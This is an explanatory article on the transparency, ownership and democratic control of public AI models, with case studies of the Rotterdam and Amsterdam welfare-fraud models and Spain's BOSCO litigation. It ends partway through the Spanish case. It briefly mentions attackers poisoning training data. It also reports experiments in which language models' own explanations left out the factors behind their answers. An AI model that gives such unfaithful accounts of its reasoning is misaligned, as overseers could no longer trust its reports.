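# Transparency and democratic control of publicly owned AI models

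## What public ownership of an AI model means and what there is to inspect

A publicly owned AI model is one that a public body builds and owns, or one from a company in which the public holds shares. Public ownership is part of a wider programme that its supporters call public AI, meaning AI that public institutions fund or provide, that the public can use, and that is accountable to public institutions. A handful of private companies now build most of the models people use, and they decide which texts a model learns from, which requests it refuses and how much outsiders find out about either. Supporters of public ownership want citizens or their representatives to share in those decisions.

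Furendal notes in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) that machine learning is a set of mathematical methods that nobody can own. But a person, a company or a state can own a particular system built with those methods. Owning a language model mainly means owning its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine what the model does. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it, train it further or delete it.

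### Three forms of public ownership

Public ownership is most direct when a public body builds the model itself. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institution, trained the Spanish model Alia on its own supercomputer, and a Swiss public consortium trained the model Apertus on public machines.

In other cases, the state provides money or computing time for a model that someone else builds. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. This support does not by itself make the state the owner of the weights, so such models are publicly owned only in a loose sense. The state's influence comes from any conditions it attaches to the grant.

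The public can also own part of a developer, as in American proposals for government stakes in AI companies. Furendal lists several routes to public ownership: a sovereign wealth fund or pension scheme buys stock in AI companies, companies hand over part of their profits as shares to a citizens' fund under democratic control, or the state nationalises a developer outright. Short of nationalisation, the public owns a fraction of the company, which goes on building the model as before.

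### From data to deployment

Building a language model takes several stages, and the developer makes choices at each stage that it could disclose. The most detailed checklist is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards.

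To build a model, developers first collect data. They crawl the web, license archives, pay people to write, reuse conversations with their own customers and generate text with other models, then filter the results. A developer could disclose its largest sources, payment terms, filtering rules and the share of each language, or it could publish the data itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains that such disclosure would show whether rights holders consented, whether the data contain images of child abuse, whether an attacker could have inserted poisoned material, and whether one company holds an exclusive licence to a source.

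Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the true next token received the probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p equals 1 and grows as p shrinks. The software then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens. For this stage, a developer could publish the model's size and design, the training code, the computing power and energy used, the cost, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Taxpayers have an interest in the cost. The checkpoints are more useful to researchers, who can compare early copies with late ones to find out when an ability or a bias appeared.

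After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training shapes how it answers, what it refuses and which values it expresses. Developers first train the model on sample answers. Then people or a second model, called a judge model, compare or score the model's own answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers write a charter, a set of principles for the model to follow, and have the judge model score answers by how well they fit it. The sample answers, the instructions to human raters, the charter and the judge model's scores would show whose judgement the model reproduces. Post-training is probably the most political part of the process for a public owner, and developers often keep it private even when they release the weights publicly.

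Inspection should also cover pre-training and data selection, because developers make critical safety decisions at those stages too, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference paper "Position: If open source is to win, it must go public". Much of what matters for safety is already fixed by the time developers release the weights.

When operators deploy a model, they add a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation), filters, and updates that may change the model from one month to the next. A change log, the system prompt, usage statistics and incident reports would let outsiders see what the model does in practice. They would also help researchers who test a model through its maker's interface. Tan and colleagues note that these researchers often cannot confirm which version they are testing or whether it matches the one the public uses.

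Nobody can read a model's weights the way they would read a law or a computer program, but researchers can use them for experiments. A researcher who has the weights can record the model's internal activity while it answers, alter that activity and see what changes. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, offers this kind of access remotely, on open models, to researchers who lack the hardware to run them.

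### Levels of openness

Developers' choices about disclosure fall into four levels.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through a website or paid interface | How the model responds to the questions they put |
| Open-weight | The weights as well | Internal activity, and behaviour without the developer looking on |
| Fully open | Also the training data or the means to rebuild them, and the training code | What the model learned from and how the developer filtered it |
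| Fully auditable | Also a training process that outsiders can repeat step by step with exactly the same result | Whether the published weights really came from the published data and code |

In everyday speech, "open source AI" usually means an open-weight model, which discloses much less than open source software, where the published code is the complete blueprint. With open weights, Tan and colleagues write, outsiders get "only the finished artifact". They can observe what the model does but have little way to find out why. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI.

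Making a fully open model fully auditable is technically hard. Two training runs on the same data with the same code usually end in slightly different weights, because chips working in parallel add numbers in a varying order and the rounding differs each time. So an outsider who repeats a fully open run and gets a different result cannot tell whether the cause is harmless rounding or text that the developer left off the list of training data. The OPEN-1B project aims to make training exactly repeatable, which would remove that doubt.

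All four levels describe publication, meaning what everyone may see. The alternative is confidential inspection, in which named inspectors see what the public may not. The European Union's AI Act combines the two. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and give further information, including on how they reduce risks, to public authorities and to firms that build on the model. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure to an agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the better choice, but they would often put publication first, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms before officials do. Confidential inspectors can examine personal records, security measures and trade secrets that no owner could responsibly publish, but the public has to trust what the inspectors report.

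The value of an outside audit depends on the auditor's access. When a company gives outside testers only its ordinary interface, it can watch what they do and cut them off. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from limited testing of this kind to scrutiny strong enough to support an international treaty. Tan and colleagues place most current private audits at the bottom of that scale. They argue that public funders could require the top two levels by making audit access a condition of funding.

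### What private developers disclose

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, measures what companies publish without such conditions. Thirteen companies scored an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The average fell partly because the test got harder. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Companies also cooperated less, with 30 per cent of those contacted filing a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before.

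IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest result in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that these two companies share nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or their steps against those risks. The project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the four indicators about the model itself, which cover matters such as size and design. Open weights did not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, scored 32 and 26.

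IBM's result suggests that secrecy on this scale is a choice rather than a technical necessity, although IBM does not compete at the frontier, among the most capable models, where the commercial reasons for secrecy are strongest. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Newer models have since replaced those the index covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The index also leaves out universities and nonprofit developers, so it has no score for a model like Alia to compare with the companies' scores.

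### Transparency, democratic control and political accountability

Transparency, democratic control and political accountability can each exist without the other two, but debates about public AI often conflate them. Transparency means that outsiders can see how a model was built and how it works. Democratic control is the power of citizens or their representatives to change or stop a model's training or use. Political accountability is the duty to explain decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences.

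OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is transparent in that anyone can study its weights, data and code. But voters have no say in what the institute trains next, and the institute does not have to explain its decisions to any parliament.

A public body can have some control over an AI model without transparency. For example, a city council that rents a closed model for its help desk can vote to switch the service off, even if no councillor has seen any of the training data and the supplier has no duty to explain anything.

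OpenAI's dealings with two American states come close to an example of accountability alone. In October 2025 the company reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure. Under the Californian memorandum, its nonprofit foundation kept control of the business and had to appoint, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site hostile to the company, reports that the foundation met this condition about six weeks before the deadline, but objects that only two of its eleven directors are now separate from the company. Public officials therefore set a binding condition on who sits on a board, but it did not let the public see the training data or give them any say over the model.

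Transparency is still the usual starting point for the other two. Bommasani and colleagues call it an instrumental goal that provides a foundation for accountability but is often not enough without some way to verify what a developer discloses.

### The case for public AI

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) make an early American case for public AI in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*. They observe that three companies control about two thirds of the cloud computing on which developers train and run models, and that models built on those terms will tend to serve their owners' interests. They propose a public option, in which a federal agency would build general-purpose models and offer them at a reasonable price alongside private ones. They say the government should decide which data to use, what feedback should shape the model's behaviour, and whose interests come first when the operator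 limits harm. For scale, they point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023.

They also acknowledge that a new administration could remake the agency they propose, and they insist that a technology people rely on every day cannot be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". This is in tension with the rest of their argument, because protecting the agency from the next government also makes it harder for voters to change the model through elections.

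*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a European white paper from the Bertelsmann Foundation and the think tank Open Future, sets out three criteria for a public AI system: its components should be accessible, it should serve public goals, and it should be under public control. The paper ranks projects on a six-step "gradient of publicness". Alia is on the top step. OLMo is one step lower because the Allen Institute relied on Google's machines to train it, although the model is open in every other respect. One of the paper's policy goals is to have at least one fully open model that comes close to the best private systems.

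Tan and colleagues argue that open model weights are of little use until someone pays for the computers that run them, keeps them up to date and builds services around them. Today the organisations able to do this are mostly large companies, which can withdraw a model or tighten its licence at will. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for the whole life of a model, and public institutions to host and maintain it. To the objection that state projects are slow and prone to capture by special interests, they reply with the examples of GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These are better evidence against incompetence than against capture, because a government has far more to gain from biasing a model that answers citizens' questions about politics than from interfering with a telescope.

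Cost is the other difficulty. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent around $900 training its first Transformer model in 2017 and around $190 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has secured more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. Even so, Tan and colleagues, who favour such projects, call its models so far unremarkable in quality compared with the leading open-weight families. Mozilla reported that the four highest-ranked models on a widely used capability index in September 2026 were all closed.

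### Does ownership bring control?

Much of the appeal of public ownership comes from the idea that whoever owns a thing decides what happens to it. Furendal makes a democratic case for public ownership, arguing that the managers of an AI company make decisions that affect everyone, though no electorate has authorised them to do so. Good intentions or internal ethics rules do not solve this problem, because a decision-maker whose interests happen to match the public's still does not represent the public. According to this argument, if the public owned the company, the public's representatives would make those decisions.

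Furendal also shows how easily the inference fails. Where the state is not democratic, "collective" ownership gives a small political elite control of the model. Where thousands of people own shares, the managers they employ tend to hold the real power. Some technology companies also issue two classes of stock so that founders keep a majority of the votes, and Meta is the extreme case. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds 15 that carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 per cent. A public fund that buys 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares gets 20 votes, less than 9 per cent. Even a large shareholder normally votes on directors and major transactions, not on training data or a charter.

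Ownership is not strictly necessary either. Sieker and colleagues hold that public infrastructure need not belong to the state or come from a public institution, so long as the public governs or oversees it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that what matters is who has the right to decide, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities run shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One of Ostrom's tests is whether most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A cooperative with no link to the state could pass this test, while a state agency that trains a model in secret would fail it.

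These objections do not apply to one argument for ownership. Regulation can constrain a company only while the legislature can freely pass and enforce it, and a sufficiently rich AI company may be able to lobby, or threaten to move its investment, until the legislature gives in. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership strongest as a counterweight to private power that could undermine democratic institutions. This argument concerns how much power private owners accumulate. Public ownership does not by itself open a training set to anyone or give citizens a way to alter a model.

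The word "public" on a model's label therefore settles little, and a particular case has to answer four questions:

1. What did the owner or developer open: the data, the code, the weights, the rules of post-training, or only the model's answers?
2. To whom did they open it: to everyone, or to named inspectors bound to confidentiality?
3. Who could change or stop the model as a result, and who had to answer for it?
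4. What stayed hidden?

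## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare fraud models opened to outsiders

The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam each directly owned a machine-learning model that selected welfare recipients for investigation, and each let journalists examine it. The models are tiny compared with a language model and only turn facts about a person into a risk score, so outsiders could analyze them in ways that nobody can yet analyze a large language model. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of Rotterdam's model and handed it over to the city in 2018, while Amsterdam's own staff built theirs.

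A high score could lead to a harmful investigation. Dutch welfare investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and visit their homes. Imane (not her real name), a Rotterdam mother whose story the Pulitzer Center republished, lost her benefits for two days because officials said she had brought the wrong bank statements. She had done nothing wrong, and she said it took her two years to recover.

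### Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city ranked all of them by a score between 0 and 1, treated the top tenth as high-risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. According to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that led the examination, the model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are female. Each answer determines the next question, and the final answer determines the value the tree assigns. In Rotterdam's model, each person went through up to nine questions per tree. The training software built 500 trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combined their values into the final score.

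The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of their last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Fifty-four of these were caseworkers' personal judgements, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED's account of the investigation, reprinted by the Pulitzer Center. When a caseworker wrote a general comment, the software recorded only that a comment existed, so praise for someone's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about it.

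The model's training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. About half were labelled as having broken the rules, although checks on randomly chosen recipients found irregularities in only about 21 per cent. Many of the investigations had started from anonymous tips or from sweeps of particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. The label also covered honest mistakes on forms. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. Age was nevertheless the most influential input, and being young raised the score.

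The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better at detecting violations than random selection. If random checks find irregularities in 21 people out of 100, checks guided by the model would find them in about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

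### Two years of information requests

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) recounts how the reporters sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries over two years. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted that shared its code. The reporters received the material in stages, and each part made different findings possible.

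| Material | How the reporters got it | What they could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, list of inputs, internal evaluations | The city released it after the first request | What went into the model, how accurate the city thought it was, and that the code contained a bias test |
| Trained model file | The city released it later, facing possible court action | The score of any real or invented claimant, and the effect of changing one attribute |
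| Training data without the fraud labels | The city disclosed it by accident | How groups of real people scored, and which groups were missing |
| Fraud labels | The city refused | Nothing, so error rates for each group remain unknown |

Much of what the public knows about the model comes from data that Rotterdam released by mistake. The city had refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent the reporters a web page of charts, one for each input. The page's code contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. Rotterdam said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data, which they decided to do only after publication.

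In the United States, information requests usually fail earlier. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes agencies that refuse to release even test results because the vendor considers them a trade secret. Lawyers in Michigan spent years fighting an unemployment system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and one lawyer was still unsure whether he had seen the actual algorithm. Rotterdam had taken over its model from Accenture, which probably made the model easier to release, but the city still handed over the model file only after long negotiation. A Spanish court has since recognised a firmer right to source code.

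### Changing one attribute at a time

With the model file, the reporters could invent a claimant, change one fact and see how the score changed. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000 recipients ordered from lowest to highest risk. People beyond roughly place 27,000 were at risk of investigation. When the reporters changed only the man's gender, his rank rose by 4,542 places, to 21,357.

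The woman was still below the cut-off. Having two children moved her up another 2,134 places, a recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. She was then at place 28,717 and likely to be investigated. These rankings are estimates, because the reporters had to simulate the full list from an average and a spread that the city gave them.

The jump of 4,542 places applies to this man. In a decision tree, the answer about gender can determine which questions follow, so being female may raise one person's score sharply and lower another's. To measure the effect across many people, the reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. In the female copy, 11.3 per cent of people were above the high-risk line, compared with 9 per cent in the male copy. Women were therefore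 about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as otherwise identical men.

The same method showed a much larger effect for language. Changing the roughly 20 inputs that measured language skills from good to poor Dutch made the same people 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. That objection holds even if people with poor Dutch break the rules more often.

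Changing one attribute at a time does not measure a model's effect on real groups, because people who share one attribute often share others. In the training data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. When the reporters changed only parenthood and gave everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the over-representation came from other attributes common among parents, such as a long past relationship. With only the model file, the reporters could have measured the direct effect of parenthood, but they needed the leaked records to measure the full disparity.

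Without the fraud labels, the reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, or whether the groups it flagged broke the rules more often. Even the labels would not have fully answered these questions, because they record only what investigators found among the people they chose to investigate.

*Rotterdam risk scores* presents a public website where anyone can now run the city's actual model on facts they enter and see the path through all 500 trees. The explanation of one score, 0.6661, lists more than a hundred conditions, including the number of outgoing phone calls and the person's age when they had their first child. Although the public can see everything the model does with a claimant's data, a claimant would still struggle to explain why it selected them.

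### Who stopped the Rotterdam model

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before the journalists' report came out and before the reporters had the model file. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) instead says that the city discontinued the algorithm in 2023, after the report.

In 2021 the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms, that the ethical choices behind the welfare model were impossible to trace, and that the model's use of low literacy could produce biased results. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. Rotterdam said it had already changed the model's inputs four times to try to remove bias. That same year, Richard Moti, the alderman (a member of the city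 executive) responsible for welfare, maintained that neither the input nor the output was biased.

National politicians had less influence. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the interior minister declined to judge whether Rotterdam's model was lawful, saying that was for the city, the data protection authority and the courts. She also confirmed that authorities have no general duty to tell people beforehand that they are under investigation. But once an investigation begins, officials must tell the person that an algorithm led to it and explain how the algorithm works. The explanation of a single Rotterdam score is so long that a caseworker probably could not have met that duty in a useful way.

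The audit office later reviewed the city's use of algorithms again at the city council's request. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipal officials, reports that the auditors found more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in use, while the city's public register listed 20 algorithms in all. Their main criticism was that officials were still deciding which risks were acceptable. Marjolein van Asselt, the office's director, told the council that politicians should decide this.

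### Amsterdam's simpler model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. Smart Check would take over from caseworkers in screening new welfare applications and sending the doubtful ones to investigators. Until then, more than half of the investigations had found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped to investigate fewer applications and find more errors.

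Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's model, Smart Check, as an explainable boosting machine. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so its designers can plot how the score changes as, say, a person's assets rise. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Smart Check sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

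A model that leaves out gender can still treat men and women unequally, because its other inputs may differ between them. Leaving out gender also rules out the test that worked in Rotterdam, since there is no gender field to change. An auditor can then find any bias only by comparing what happened to real men and women, which requires private records.

Amsterdam found a way around this problem. When the reporters asked for material in early 2023, the city gave them its code and documentation without resistance, and later several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests on those records and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust the city, which could have altered the figures. They saw no sign that it had, but staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

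### The Participation Council's objections

The people whom Smart Check would screen had an early advisory role. In the autumn of 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member panel of benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise Amsterdam on welfare policy. The panel's comments led the city to reduce the number of inputs and to drop age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a joint investigation led by MIT Technology Review and other newsrooms.

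The panel still rejected the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the panel would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, on the city's own Open Research Amsterdam website, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the panel with "valuable input", but doesn't mention that the panel had asked the city to stop.

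Survey research gives a reason to take such a panel seriously. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and their colleagues asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain to choose between a slow decision on benefits by a human official and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other respondents to accept the AI, as the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) summarises. People who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, while recipients judged the other group's views correctly. Telling people they could appeal to a human official made little difference.

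*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* reports a further experiment, in which Americans as a whole accepted a loss of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy for each percentage point gained in speed. Benefit recipients cared less about speed than non-recipients, who again misjudged recipients' preferences. The surveys concerned decisions on benefits rather than fraud checks, and none took place in the Netherlands. Still, they suggest that a city council whose members have mostly never claimed welfare could misjudge claimants' wishes even while sincerely trying to represent them.

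### Choosing a measure of fairness

To correct a model for bias, a city first has to decide what counts as bias. In one set of results for the original Smart Check, the model flagged 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. The model was therefore more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong (40 per cent, against 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants).

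Correcting one of these gaps does not close the other. The share of flags that are wrong equals the wrong flags per applicant divided by all flags per applicant. If two groups have the same number of wrong flags per applicant but the model flags one group more often overall, that share must differ between them. The model will usually flag one group more often if more of its applications need investigation. The figures imply that caseworkers labelled about 60 in 100 non-Dutch applications and 47 in 100 Dutch ones as needing it.

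Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. This was a political choice about who should bear the model's mistakes, and city staff made it before the elected council had discussed the project.

In a trial on past applications, without consequences for the applicants, the original model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which authorities rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

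The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants that had needed investigation and of non-Western applicants that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model had learned from, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The city made no such correction for other groups, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

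### The live pilot and its end

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its earlier bias. The model also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the ones that needed investigation.

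The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, given the small number of applications, but it shows that a correction tested on one year's applicants may fail on the next year's.

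De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in the council chamber in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is an example of political accountability, because he expected to have to defend the model to people who could punish him for it. The council had played little part until then. Its members heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

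The Netherlands' national algorithm register, in which authorities describe the systems they use, remains incomplete. At the time of Rotterdam's second audit, only about 90 municipalities, fewer than half, had published entries. Smart Check's entry, listed under the machine-translated title *Researchworthiness*, gives the model's purpose, data sources and safeguards, and marks it as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, the entry still contained the claim that the model treats almost all groups more equally than current practice does, and it omitted the result of the pilot, so a citizen who relied on it would believe that Smart Check had worked.

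### Control before and after the harm

Rotterdam used its model for about four years before suspending it, and thousands of people faced investigation during that time. Amsterdam measured bias before the launch, limited its pilot to a few months and stopped when the results were poor. The experiment cost Amsterdam an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some applicants faced needless investigations during the pilot, but far fewer than in Rotterdam.

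Auditors and officials with inside access, not the journalists, stopped the models in both cities. The journalists gave the public independent evidence of what had gone wrong, and in Rotterdam they measured effects that the city had not disclosed. WIRED's reporters learned that Rotterdam had tested its model while using it, found some groups over-represented among the high scorers, and kept using it.

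Van Schie and her colleagues argue in their chapter that anyone could have spotted the Rotterdam model's biases before launch by reading its list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy in mind. This is plausible for Rotterdam, since the list included gender, language courses and past partners. But Amsterdam's model was biased, first in one direction and then in the other, even though its 15 inputs looked harmless. Reading the list of inputs can therefore give early warning of bias, but it cannot establish that a model is unbiased.

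When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the panel had always said so.

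### What carries over to language models

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that audits of this kind were possible because the models were narrow. The task was fixed in advance, every output was a score or a label, and investigators could later establish whether it was right. A language model takes on any task described in words, and there is no agreed standard of correctness for most of its answers.

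The Rotterdam method of changing one attribute carries over fairly well to language models. An auditor can give a model the same case file twice, changing only a name or the claimant's level of Dutch, and compare the answers, even without access to the weights. The auditor has to repeat the test many times because the answers can vary between runs. Comparing answers is also harder than it was with Rotterdam's model, which returned a number. A language model might describe one claimant as "aggressive" and another as "distressed", and a person has to judge whether the difference matters. The auditor cannot work through a complete list of inputs, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's 315, because any word in the file could affect the answer.

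Amsterdam's method of counting wrongful flags would also work for a language model that made one fixed yes-or-no decision, provided the city later learned which decisions were right. Relins and Birks would still treat such a tool as general-purpose AI, even if it were packaged for one narrow use. That is reasonable, because a good result would be weak evidence of how the same model would perform on another task or after an update. But the counts would be as informative about the tested task as they were for Smart Check. The city could also run outsiders' tests on private records and return only totals, as Amsterdam did, but outsiders would again have to trust the figures.

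A patient reader can follow a path through the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model, but not through a language model's weights. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but in experiments that Relins and Birks cite, such explanations often left out the factors that determined the answer. The training data are also harder to check. The reporters could count 52 young people among 12,707 and see at once why scores for the young were unreliable. An auditor can count how often a group appears in a training set of trillions of words, but cannot easily connect the count to any particular answer.

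Human review also becomes harder when a model produces a fluent summary of a case instead of a score. An investigator who receives a score of 0.6 knows they still have to check the case. To notice that a summary left something out, they may have to read the whole file, in which case the summary saves no time.

The political controls carry over to language models, since they do not depend on how a model works. But a city that wants a panel like Amsterdam's for a language model has to decide who should sit on it. Smart Check affected people applying for welfare in one city, and Groot Wassink could end it without disrupting anything else. A general-purpose model may serve schools, hospitals and tax offices at once, so it affects groups with conflicting interests. Switching it off because it harms one group would take it away from the others.

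## Spain: a court-ordered right to source code and a state language model

Rotterdam chose, reluctantly, to release its model, but in Spain a court has ordered the national government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a state-owned program that determines which households get a discount on their electricity bills. The case began with a request from Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions. It ended in September 2025, when Spain's Supreme Court recognised Civio's right to the code in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). BOSCO's code is a translation of the regulations into a programming language, not a learned model. The Spanish state also owns a language model, Alia, and this difference affects how far the judgment can reach.

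### How BOSCO works

A household applies for the discount through its electricity company. The company enters its members' details, and BOSCO checks them against official records, including those of the tax agency and social security. For most applicants, BOSCO compares income with a limit that depends on household size and on circumstances such as disability or gender-based violence. Large families and some pensioners qualify whatever their income. Under the rules the court described, the discount was 35 per cent for "vulnerable" consumers and 50 per cent for "severely vulnerable" ones.

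The company then sees whether the applicant meets the requirements, and it must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. The court thought it reasonable to keep the reasons from the company, which doesn't need to know a customer's income or family history, but applicants have no separate way to learn why they were refused.

An applicant who disagrees with BOSCO's result complains to the consumer services. Susana de la Sierra explains why in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*. The result is a kind of preliminary official step, and a private company carries out the final act of putting the discount on the bill. Applicants therefore have to rely on consumer law and cannot challenge the result in the administrative courts as they would an ordinary official decision.

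### Seven years of litigation

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that reviews refusals. The ministry then argued that a computer program was neither "content" nor a "document" and so was not public information. It added that disclosure would endanger national security, public security and personal data, and would let others copy the program.

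In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which it considered protected by the state's copyright. It rejected the security arguments because the ministry had barely explained them. Civio received a "functional analysis" of what the program does and how, and a set of "test cases" listing situations an applicant might be in and the program's response to each.

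Later that year, Civio reported that BOSCO was turning away eligible people. Civio told the court that the program had refused widows and demanded from large families a form of consent that the regulations did not require. Civio found these errors without the source code, so documentation alone can expose a good deal. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents the complete code as the way to find out whether there are more errors.

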